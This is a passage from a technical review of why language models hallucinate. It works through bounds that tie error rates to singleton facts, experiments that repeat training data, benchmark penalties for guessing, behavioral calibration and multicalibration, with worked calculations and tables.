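The same proof extends to prompts if it is applied to pairs of a prompt c and a response r. If the coin lands tails, the test draws a prompt and then a random wrong response to it. The term |𝓥|/|𝓔| becomes max |𝓥_c| / min |𝓔_c|, the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt.

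The theorem does not specify why a model might fail to recognize valid outputs. For example, the model may be unsuited to the task, or the answer may be too hard to compute. To quantify the error on facts missing from the training data, we need to know the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on them.

### Arbitrary facts, prompts and abstention

Kalai and colleagues answer this question for arbitrary facts. In their setup, each prompt c has a set of possible answers, and the correct one is chosen uniformly at random, independently of all other prompts. In the training distribution, the response to c is the correct answer with probability α_c and "I don't know" otherwise. Both responses are valid, and every other answer is an error. The singleton rate sr is the number of prompts whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training items N. "I don't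 know" responses count towards N but not as answers.

For any training method, with probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min |𝓔_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

There is also an efficient method that produces a model with δ = 0 and, with probability at least 99%,

err ≤ sr − sr/(max |𝓔_c| + 1) + 13/√N.

The lower bound follows from the classification theorem and the fact that the classifier is wrong half the time on prompts that the training data never answer. The trained model can't depend on the correct answer to such a prompt, so we can treat that answer as chosen at random after training. If the classifier accepts a share q of the possible answers, it rejects the correct one with probability 1 − q and accepts a random wrong one with probability q. Correct and wrong answers are equally common in the test, so the error rate is (1 − q)/2 + q/2 = 1/2, whatever q is.

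The classifier therefore does no better than a coin toss on prompts without an answer in the training data, so 2 err_v is at least about as large as the missing mass. The missing mass here is the probability that the next training item would answer a prompt that no earlier item had answered, and the singleton rate estimates it. Each prompt has two valid responses, so the ratio of valid to wrong responses gives the term 2/min |𝓔_c|.

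The model in the upper bound memorizes every answer in its training data, even those that appear only once. For all other prompts, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response occurs in the training distribution and otherwise picks an answer at random. It therefore makes no errors on singletons, only on prompts that the training data did not answer. A real model may also get facts wrong that appeared once in its training data, but those errors would add to the ones that the theorem predicts.

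This model is calibrated at every threshold, not only the one that defines δ, so requiring a match at more thresholds would not raise the lower bound by much. But the construction assumes that the model encodes how often people abstain on each prompt.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not prevent most of these errors, according to Kalai and colleagues. In the upper-bound model, this is because the model abstains as often as the people who wrote the text, and they may have known things that it does not. Someone writing an obituary, for example, knows the person's birthday and has no reason to express doubt about it. Suppose that 25% of prompts concern people whose birthdays the training data never give, and that the text would state the date for 80% of these prompts and abstain on the rest. The missing mass is then 20%. A model that matches the text also states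 a date for 80% of these prompts, but it has to guess, so it is wrong on almost 20% of all prompts.

### The birthday calculation

Suppose 20% of training items give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the training data. Each person has 364 wrong dates, and the model is calibrated at the threshold, so δ = 0. With 100 million training items, the lower bound is

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln 10⁸)/10⁴ = 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 18.0%,

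and the upper bound is

0.20 − 0.20/365 + 13/10⁴ ≈ 20.1%.

The bounds are much further apart for smaller training sets:

| Training items | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | None | 24.1% |
| 10⁶ | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10⁸ | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10¹⁰ | 19.3% | 20.0% |

Below about 330,000 items, the lower bound is negative and so excludes nothing. A model trained on less data would not necessarily make fewer errors at the same singleton rate. With a million items, the proof guarantees that the missing mass is within 1.1 percentage points of the singleton rate. Most of the drop to 7.7% occurs because the proof replaces this margin with a much larger one to get a shorter formula.

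The lower bound applies to every calibrated model in this setting, but the upper bound describes only the best one, so a calibrated model that memorized its training data poorly could have an error rate far above 20%.

Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This summary omits the correction terms, and readers could take it to refer to 20% of people. Both figures are weighted by how often each birthday comes up. If a few famous people account for most of the prompts, a model with an error rate of 20% could be wrong about the great majority of people.

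The theorem assumes that prompts come from the same distribution as the training data, which Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic. They expect higher error rates when this assumption fails. Higher rates are likely if users ask about people more obscure than those the training text usually mentions, but users who ask mainly about celebrities should see fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that prompts can raise or lower the error rate. A prompt that contains the relevant facts can let the model avoid errors, while one that asks for the names of "The 15 Elves of San Salami" has no factual completion.

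### Facts that the theorems do not cover

If every fact of some kind appears many times in the training data, the singleton rate is zero and the lower bound disappears. Kalai and colleagues give the example of country capitals, which language models rarely get wrong. Celebrities' birthdays also appear often. The bound is highest for the kinds of facts that usually appear only once, such as details from an ordinary person's obituary or the notes of a town meeting.

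A lower bound of zero does not guarantee correct answers. Published books and articles should have a low singleton rate, since authors advertise their work and many indexes list it. Even uncited papers usually appear on a CV and in several databases. But invented references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself causes these errors, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, a model could avoid them by looking up titles in a database built from its own training data.

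The theorems also exclude facts that follow from a rule. Kalai and Vempala's example is 572 < 120523, which a model that has learned to compare numbers can get right even if it never appears in the training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes the same distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model must learn from observations, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. If we counted all statements together, the missing mass would include countless true inequalities and would overstate the number of unavoidable errors.

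### Are real facts ever arbitrary?

Few real facts are as unpredictable as the theorems require. Someone who eats at the same restaurant every day will probably eat there tomorrow. A person's name may suggest a nationality, and a profession may suggest a university. Kalai and Vempala accept that models may make fewer errors when such patterns exist, and they exclude people who always eat the same lunch from their main example.

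They also prove a version of the theorem for facts that are only partly arbitrary. It allows any unseen statement to be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, with a similar limit on expected frequencies, and multiplies the term 3e⁻ˢ/η by r. *Innovation* describes this kind of relaxation as worsening the constants in proportion to r.

However, r can be enormous, because it depends on the most predictable statement. With a singleton rate of 20% and 99% confidence, the bound is vacuous if even one unseen statement has more than a 1 in 1,500 chance of being true. One person with regular eating habits could cause this, even if millions of other people's lunches were completely unpredictable. One predictable lunch hardly changes the overall error rate, so this is a weakness of the proof more than of its conclusion. The natural remedy is to exclude predictable facts and apply the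 theorem to the rest.

The later theorem's lower bound is also sensitive to the number of plausible wrong answers, and it can fall far below the actual error rate when there are few. Suppose clues narrow each unseen answer to 12 equally likely options, so that |𝓔_c| is 11. With 100 million training items and a singleton rate of 20%, the lower bound drops from 18.0% to 0.4%. But a calibrated model that guesses among the 12 options is still wrong 11 times in 12, which gives an error rate of about 18.3%.

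A simple calculation shows how good the clues must be to substantially reduce the model's errors. Suppose the missing mass is 20%, the model knows every fact in its training data, and it never abstains. For each missing birthday, the clues give the most likely date some probability, and the other 364 dates share the rest equally. The model's probabilities match these exactly.

| Probability of the best candidate | Error rate, sampled answer | Error rate, top answer |
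|---|---|---|
| 1/365 (no clues) | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| 10% | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| 50% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 3.8% | 2.0% |

Clues that make one date 36 times as likely as a blind guess barely change the error rate of sampled answers. Even when the clues point to the right date half the time, three quarters of the errors remain. The objection is right that the exact bounds seldom apply to real facts, but weak patterns do little to reduce a calibrated model's errors. The errors largely disappear only when the clues nearly settle the answer, and a fact like that is closer to one that follows from a rule.

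When partial clues make some dates more likely than others, a model also makes fewer errors by always giving the most likely date than by sampling. If one date has a 50% probability and the rest is spread thinly over many others, this lowers the error rate by a third, from about 75% to 50%.

Kalai and Vempala mention two other ways real text differs from their assumptions. Facts can overlap, as in the example of Alexa Wilkins's lunch. Real documents also contain many facts, which might make models less likely to hallucinate. They leave open how much either difference would lower the minimum error rate.

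## Can a model avoid these falsehoods by giving up calibration?

Some language models never state a falsehood, as long as their training data contain none. Kalai and colleagues give three examples: a model that repeats randomly chosen training texts, a model that always answers "I don't know", and a model that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise abstains. These models are consistent with their theorem because all three are badly calibrated to their training text.

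The single-threshold gap δ measures how badly the database model is calibrated. In the earlier example, the training data lack the birthdays for 25% of prompts, and a calibrated model is wrong on almost 20%. The database model outputs the dates it has and abstains on the other 25%. It gives each of these responses a probability of 100%, but they would match the text for only 80% of prompts: the 75% with known dates and the 5% for which the text also contains an abstention. Its δ is therefore 0.2, which is just enough to cancel the missing mass in the lower bound.

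In OpenAI's summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can abstain when uncertain. But most ways of being miscalibrated do not reduce a model's errors.

### Why novel statements matter

The three error-free models only make claims found in their training data, except for the calculator's sums, which follow from rules. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava show that this is why the models avoid falsehoods. They define the innovation rate of a model g as g(U), the total probability it gives to the set U of statements outside its training data. A developer can estimate this rate by sampling outputs and counting how many are new, without knowing which statements are true.

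Das and Srivastava keep two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions: true statements are rare, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. They then prove three links between calibration, innovation and hallucination:

- A calibrated model innovates whenever there is any missing mass. At least one true statement is then missing from the training data. Its group has a positive total probability in the source, and a calibrated model spreads that total evenly over the group.
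- A model that hallucinates must innovate, because every statement in the training data is true.
- A model that innovates also hallucinates, with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, where K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of unseen ones.

They also show how much of the novel output is false. With probability at least 1 − η,

error rate ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(η|U|)).

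Suppose K is 0.1% of |U|. Each unseen statement then has at most a 0.1% chance of being true, so on average at most 0.1% of the model's novel output is true. By Markov's inequality, the chance that more than 2% of it is true is at most 0.1/2, or 5%. So with 95% confidence, at least 98% of the novel output is false. As in Kalai and Vempala's proof, this holds no matter how the model divides its probability among the unseen statements.

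Miscalibration therefore helps only if it reduces innovation. Take the earlier source of birthdays, but with a small training sample that mentions only Einstein and Curie. Here are three models with the same generative miscalibration:

| | Einstein | Curie | Private people | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 40% | 20% | 40% | |
| Model that repeats more | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Model that reshuffles known facts | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.2 |
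| Model that invents more | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.2 |

Each model has to guess the private people's birthdays, so it gets almost all of them wrong. The three models' error rates are about 20%, 40% and 60%. Kalai and Vempala's lower bound, roughly the missing mass minus miscalibration, is 20% for all three, but only the model that repeats more has an error rate close to it.

The new theorem gives a much weaker guarantee of how much calibration forces a model to innovate. Kalai and Vempala also assumed that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency. Without this assumption, Das and Srivastava can guarantee only that a calibrated model's innovation rate is at least the missing mass divided by K + 1. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 20%, that is 0.00002%. However, their bound on novel output does not weaken as the training set grows, which rules out the possibility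 that more data alone would make novel statements reliable.

Das and Srivastava tested the idea on simple models that predict each word from the one to six words before it. They trained these models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked a human and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of generated texts judged not to be reviews closely tracked the share that were new. However, this test measures whether a text makes sense as a review, not whether its claims are true.

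### When a model can recognize unseen truths

Das and Srivastava's result depends on the assumption that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this assumption would make discovery almost impossible for any model. In science, existing data often make some untested ideas more plausible than others. They therefore add a "frontier" of candidate statements, each with a probability of being true between two limits, α and β.

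If γ is the average probability that the candidates a model proposes are true, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations on the frontier is

γ/(1 − γ).

A model whose candidates have a 50% chance of being true makes one discovery per hallucination. The ratio of discoveries to hallucinations is one to nine at 10% and nine to one at 90%. If the model is calibrated, the singleton rate limits both discoveries and hallucinations, because they come from the same missing mass.

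The researchers trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose chemical formulas with specified properties. They counted an output as a discovery if it exactly matched the formula of a material that entered a database after the training data ended. They also tested the models on edits to DNA sequences. In both tasks, discoveries rose steadily as the singleton rate of the training data rose from 0% to 100%. In a test of gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same database snapshot as its training data, hallucinations also rose with the singleton rate.

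For materials, a singleton was a combination of chemical elements that appeared once in the training set. Discoveries might have risen with the singleton rate simply because the training data were more varied. To check this, the researchers fixed the number of distinct combinations at 5,000 in sets of 10,000 examples, and discoveries still rose with the singleton rate. However, they chose the singleton rate of each training set, whereas the Good–Turing estimate assumes random draws from a source. The experiments therefore support the link between rare examples and discovery better than they support the exact bounds.

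Checking a model's outputs can also distinguish new ideas from errors. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on those outputs may reduce hallucination even if the model continues to innovate. Uzunoglu and colleagues cite an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps. Levent Alpöge found the counterexample with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and anyone can verify it by calculation. Checking a private person's birthday, however, requires an outside record.

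### Repeating part of the training data

Miao and Kearns deliberately made models miscalibrated to see whether they would state fewer falsehoods. PNAS published their study in February 2026, with Kalai and Vempala as reviewers. The study began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year from the film database IMDb. The researchers varied how often facts were repeated, trained each model on 10,000 statements and had it generate 10,000 more.

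As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem permits an error rate this far below the singleton rate only if the model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration did increase with the singleton rate. But the singleton rate alone does not determine how often a model is wrong. A bigram model predicts each word from only the one before it, so it can attach one film's director to another film's year. When Das and Srivastava repeated the experiment with biographies, models that used at least three previous words rarely produced anything new and so rarely erred.

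Miao and Kearns then counted some of the bigram models' training examples twice. Repeating about 6% of them halved hallucination in some cases. Repeating every example had no effect, because the benefit comes from favoring some facts over others, and repeating them all leaves their relative frequencies unchanged.

They also trained four older neural language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again led to fewer hallucinations. Using biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%, the researchers trained T5-Small normally for the first two thirds of training, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times, so that these examples made up about a third of the training text from then on. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose.

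The best time to repeat examples differed between the two families:

| Examples repeated | T5-Small and T5-Large | GPT-2 Medium and Large |
|---|---|---|
| In the last stage | Fewer hallucinations | More hallucinations |
| In the first stage | Little or no change | 8–10% fewer hallucinations |
| In both stages | Little or no change | Little or no change |

Miao and Kearns recommend repetition in the final stage, but their results support this only for the T5 models. GPT-2 is closer in design to most current language models, and late repetition made it worse. The study also does not show why repeating examples in both stages cancels the benefit.

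Miao and Kearns's claim that the method does not sacrifice accuracy also needs qualification. T5-Small's accuracy on direct questions stayed near its level before the repetition began, but ordinary training would have continued to improve it. They warn, too, that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. Uzunoglu and colleagues found a related problem when they trained gpt-oss-20b on the same materials data three or five times instead of once. Its expected calibration error rose with the singleton rate, and the extra singletons no longer led to more discoveries.

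### Validity and breadth

Repeating known facts makes a model's output more reliable but less varied. A separate line of theory studies this trade-off without using calibration. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan considered a generator that sees valid examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new valid ones. They proved that this is possible even when the generator can never identify the language, as Das and Srivastava explain.

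Suppose the valid outputs are all the multiples of some unknown whole number, and the generator has been given 12, 24 and 36 as examples. It can safely produce 48, because every multiple of 12 is valid whatever the unknown number is. It can't safely produce 16, which is valid if the number is 4 but not if it is 6. The generator can produce new, correct outputs by keeping to multiples of 12, though it may leave out other valid ones.

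Later work also required the generator to cover the full range of valid outputs. Kalai and colleagues summarize the finding that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or miss some valid ones. Generative calibration also requires breadth, because the model must give enough probability to facts it has not seen. A model generating multiples of an unknown number can give up some breadth and still produce new valid outputs. Arbitrary facts have no pattern to extend, so a model can safely give only facts from its training data or abstain.

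### Why right-or-wrong grading favors guessing

A model can avoid errors without repeating the same few facts if it says "I don't know" instead of guessing. In a December 2025 talk about his work with Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero this way. He argued that most tests discourage this by penalizing "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

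If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p and an abstention scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, a response with factual errors may score higher than "I don't know". Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search fails.

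Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The last two columns, calculated from their results, give the score per 100 questions if each wrong answer costs one or three points:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |

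o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it makes almost four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models there was no penalty and asked for their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Its lower original score therefore came from its willingness to abstain rather than from less knowledge. But even GPT-5-mini would have scored better under either penalty by abstaining on every question.

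To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence t, a test can deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and give zero for an abstention. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Giving t points for an abstention and none for an error creates the same incentive.

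Exams have long used such penalties, as earlier versions of the American SAT did. Kalai and colleagues propose adding them to the main AI benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question. A single model can then adjust its behavior and do well at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model may do best at one threshold and a bold model at another.

They tested this proposal with a simple check against hallucination. A model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. The table shows average scores without and with the check:

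| Model | No penalty, none stated | Unstated penalty of 1 | Stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy but improves every score that includes a penalty for errors, even when the models don't know about the penalty. Penalizing errors is therefore enough to reward this check. Even without the check, telling the models the penalty raised all four of their scores. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, those scores were still negative, which means the models were still too willing to guess.

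Some evaluators now penalize errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), cites Kalai and colleagues and explains that the test's main score ranks abstentions above wrong guesses. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. It released version 1.1 in October 2026 with results for 86 models. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also reports a "net score" that gives one point for a correct answer and deducts one for a wrong answer.

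The penalty for a wrong answer can change which model ranks higher. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, compared with 43% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Gemini was therefore wrong on about 40% of all questions and Claude on about 33%. Gemini scores higher with a penalty of one point, but Claude scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 1.5 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 60%. No single penalty suits every use, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state one.

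### Behavioral calibration

A model is behaviorally calibrated if, for any stated threshold t, it answers when its chance of being right is above t and abstains otherwise. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, which avoids calculating the probability of every possible wording of an answer.

A model can meet this standard without matching the distribution of text. Suppose the database model also reports its confidence. It gives stored birthdays with 100% confidence and, if pressed to guess anyone else's, picks a date at random with 1/365 confidence. Its confidence is correct in both cases. At any threshold above 1/365, it abstains instead of guessing, so it makes no errors. But its δ is still 0.2, because it abstains on many prompts where the text would state a date. When Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models should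 be "poorly calibrated", they mean calibration to text, not confidence in answers.

Reporting confidence correctly does not by itself prevent hallucination. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but a user who ignores the confidence figures receives only falsehoods. To avoid hallucinating, the model also has to abstain when its confidence is low.

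There is some evidence that models abstain when their confidence is low, even without instructions to do so. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared GPT-4o's decisions to abstain with its confidence, calculated from its temperature-adjusted answer probabilities. The model abstained more often when its confidence was lower. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, and the shift between the two was gradual, spanning roughly ten percentage points on either side.

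Training a model to follow a stated threshold has proved harder. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. In preliminary experiments, they stated a random threshold t in each prompt and included a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers in the reward. The threshold had little effect on whether the model abstained, and the model often abstained even when a wrong answer carried no penalty.

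It worked better to have the model state its confidence q and let a separate rule withhold answers with q below t. The researchers rescaled the reward to 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this becomes

2qy − q² = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This is the same reward that RLCR uses, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. On a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, calibration error was 0.18 after this training, compared with 0.56 after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was also slightly higher, at 39.5% against 36.1%.

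The improvement carried over only partly to factual questions. The training reduced calibration error on SimpleQA from 0.82 to 0.46, while accuracy stayed at about 6%. Wu and colleagues take this as proof that a model can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge. The model became better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, but its Brier score was still 0.34, worse than the roughly 0.05 it would have scored by stating 6% confidence every time. If it had abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would still have answered at least 40% of the questions incorrectly.

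## What other errors should be expected from a calibrated model on new inputs?

A model that abstains when its confidence is low avoids errors only if that confidence is right for the questions users ask. Calibration guarantees this only on average, for one distribution of questions. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 60% and is right on 90% of type A questions and 30% of type B questions. If the two types are equally common, the model is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. If type B grows to 90% of the questions, accuracy falls to 36% (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3), although the model is as good at each type as before.

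### Errors that cancel between groups

Grouping loss is the cost of giving the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, define it as one of three parts of a proper score. Let S be the model's confidence, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Let Q be the chance that the answer is right given everything about the question, and let C be the average of Q over all answers with confidence S. For the Brier score,

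E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The first term is miscalibration, the second is grouping loss, and the third is the irreducible loss that would remain even if the model always stated Q. In Murphy's decomposition, the last two terms together are uncertainty minus resolution. If the type of question is all that matters in the example, the parts are:

| | Equal shares | 90% type B |
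|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.058 |
| Grouping loss | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.150 | 0.198 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.288 |

The 60% confidence differs from Q by 30 points on every question, so miscalibration and grouping loss add up to 0.09 in both columns. With equal shares, the errors cancel and calibration tests cannot detect them, but the tests can detect most of them under the new mix.

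Grouping loss also limits how much damage a new mix can do. Let r be the factor by which each type becomes more or less common, here 0.2 for A and 1.8 for B. If accuracy within each type stays the same, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that overall accuracy can change by at most

√(grouping loss) × (standard deviation of r) = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24,

which is exactly the drop from 60% to 36%. For a model with several levels of confidence, the same limit applies at each level separately.

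Nobody can observe Q directly, because each answer is either right or wrong. But Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that any division of the questions into groups gives a lower bound on grouping loss. If answers with 70% confidence fall into two equal groups with accuracies of 60% and 80%, the grouping loss at that confidence level is at least 0.1² = 0.01. The estimate needs corrections for chance variation in small groups and for binning, which inflates grouping loss by merging different levels of confidence.

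Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found errors of this kind in Mistral-7B. They asked the model for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how consistent its repeated answers were. Overall, confidence was close to accuracy. Calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The estimated grouping loss over all birth dates was only 0.002, but this figure is a lower bound and an average, so it can be small even when confidence is badly wrong for a few groups.

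### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement in 2018. A predictor f is multicalibrated for a chosen collection of groups if

E[Y | f(X) = v, X in g] = v

for every forecast v and every group g in the collection. The groups may overlap, so a question about medical regulations can belong to both medicine and law. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) motivates the idea with a perfectly calibrated model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states.

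If A and B are the groups in the example, a multicalibrated model could give type A answers a probability of 90% and type B answers 30%. This would remove the grouping loss and reduce the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15. The model would also stay calibrated on any mix of the two types, because it is calibrated within each. Gopalan and Hu add that multicalibration for a rich enough collection of groups guarantees a low loss for many loss functions at once.

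A simple algorithm can multicalibrate existing confidence scores:

1. For every group and every level of confidence, compare the confidence with the observed accuracy.
2. Find the combination where the squared gap, multiplied by its share of all cases, is largest.
3. Replace the confidence there with the observed accuracy, and repeat until all the remaining errors are small.

Each correction lowers the Brier score by the quantity in step 2. In the example, correcting type A lowers it by 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045, and correcting type B does the same. The score can't fall below zero, so the process must end. The corrections don't change the model's answers, so any gain in accuracy has to come from withholding answers whose corrected confidence is low.

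Multicalibration can require much more data than calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reducing the error to ε takes about 1/ε³ cases, compared with 1/ε² for calibration alone. For an error of one percentage point, that is roughly a million cases instead of ten thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Calibration alone takes less data because a forecaster can estimate the overall accuracy and state it every time. The 1/ε³ requirement applies when the number of groups grows, even slowly, as the permitted error shrinks. For a fixed number of groups, 1/ε² is still enough, but k overlapping groups can divide the cases into as many as 2ᵏ combinations, or 1,024 for ten groups, and each needs its own estimate.

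Someone also has to choose the groups, and errors can still cancel within them. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) multicalibrated confidence scores for answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using topics as groups. Among computer-security answers with corrected scores between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the other 53 answers. Average confidence was about 76% in both cases. The percentages imply that there were about 34 answers of the first kind, so chance is unlikely to explain the 40-point gap.

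The researchers then added groups based on the model's reasoning, such as whether the model expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. The table shows Brier scores on new questions from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and PopQA has questions about both famous and obscure subjects.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
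| Calibration without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary calibration. Grouping by reasoning helped more than grouping by topic on every benchmark except PopQA, which suggests that the score errors depended more on how the model had reasoned than on the question's subject. Each set of corrections worked best on the benchmark that supplied its data. Fedorova and colleagues warn that a predictor built for trivia answers may perform poorly on political ones.

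### When the inputs change

Multicalibration protects against a new mix of the chosen groups, but not against new questions that are harder than the old ones in the same group. The usual explanation for why base models are calibrated has a similar limit. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory requires a model to be locally loss-optimal on each question set, not only on the pretraining text as a whole. Otherwise, overconfidence on trivia could cancel out underconfidence on mathematics. They consider it plausible that models meet this requirement on question sets that resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining text.

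Researchers first studied this problem closely in image classifiers. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues distorted test images with effects such as blur and noise, and found that classifiers became less accurate and worse calibrated as the distortion increased. Calibrating the classifiers on undistorted images beforehand did not prevent this. Perez-Lebel and colleagues later found grouping loss in pretrained image and language models, especially when the test data differed from the training data.

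Language models that learn to state calibrated confidence on one kind of task can be poorly calibrated on others. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, after training on mathematics problems with RLCR, the method that adds a proper score to the reward, was well calibrated on problems from AMC, a mathematics competition, but poorly calibrated on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Training on mathematics with another method, described in *CALIBER* (2026), improved calibration on trivia and graduate-level science questions, but clear gaps between confidence and accuracy remained.

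Calibration also varies between tasks for models without such special training. *Beyond Calibration* (2026, unrelated to the 2022 paper with the same short title) asked two commercial models for their confidence before and after solving each problem. On logic problems, GPT-5.4 had a calibration error of 0.48 beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rose from 0.34 beforehand to 0.47 afterward, so writing out the reasoning made its confidence less reliable. Errors on TriviaQA were lower and changed less.

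The direction of the error is often predictable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that the models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Confidence therefore falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. A developer who moves a model from easy questions to hard ones should expect it to become overconfident.

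A change of language can have a similar effect. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages across eight model families and more than 100 languages. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) gave seven open models the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages, and took the probability of each chosen option as the model's confidence. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time in English and 60% of the time in the African languages (chance would be 50%).

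A model can be recalibrated for new inputs and still be unable to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If models answered questions in an African language starting with their most confident answers, and continued only while their error rate stayed at or below their English error rate, they could answer just 7.6% of the questions on average. Recalibrating the models separately for each language reduced the calibration error but did not raise this share, because it changed their confidence in the answers without changing how the answers ranked.

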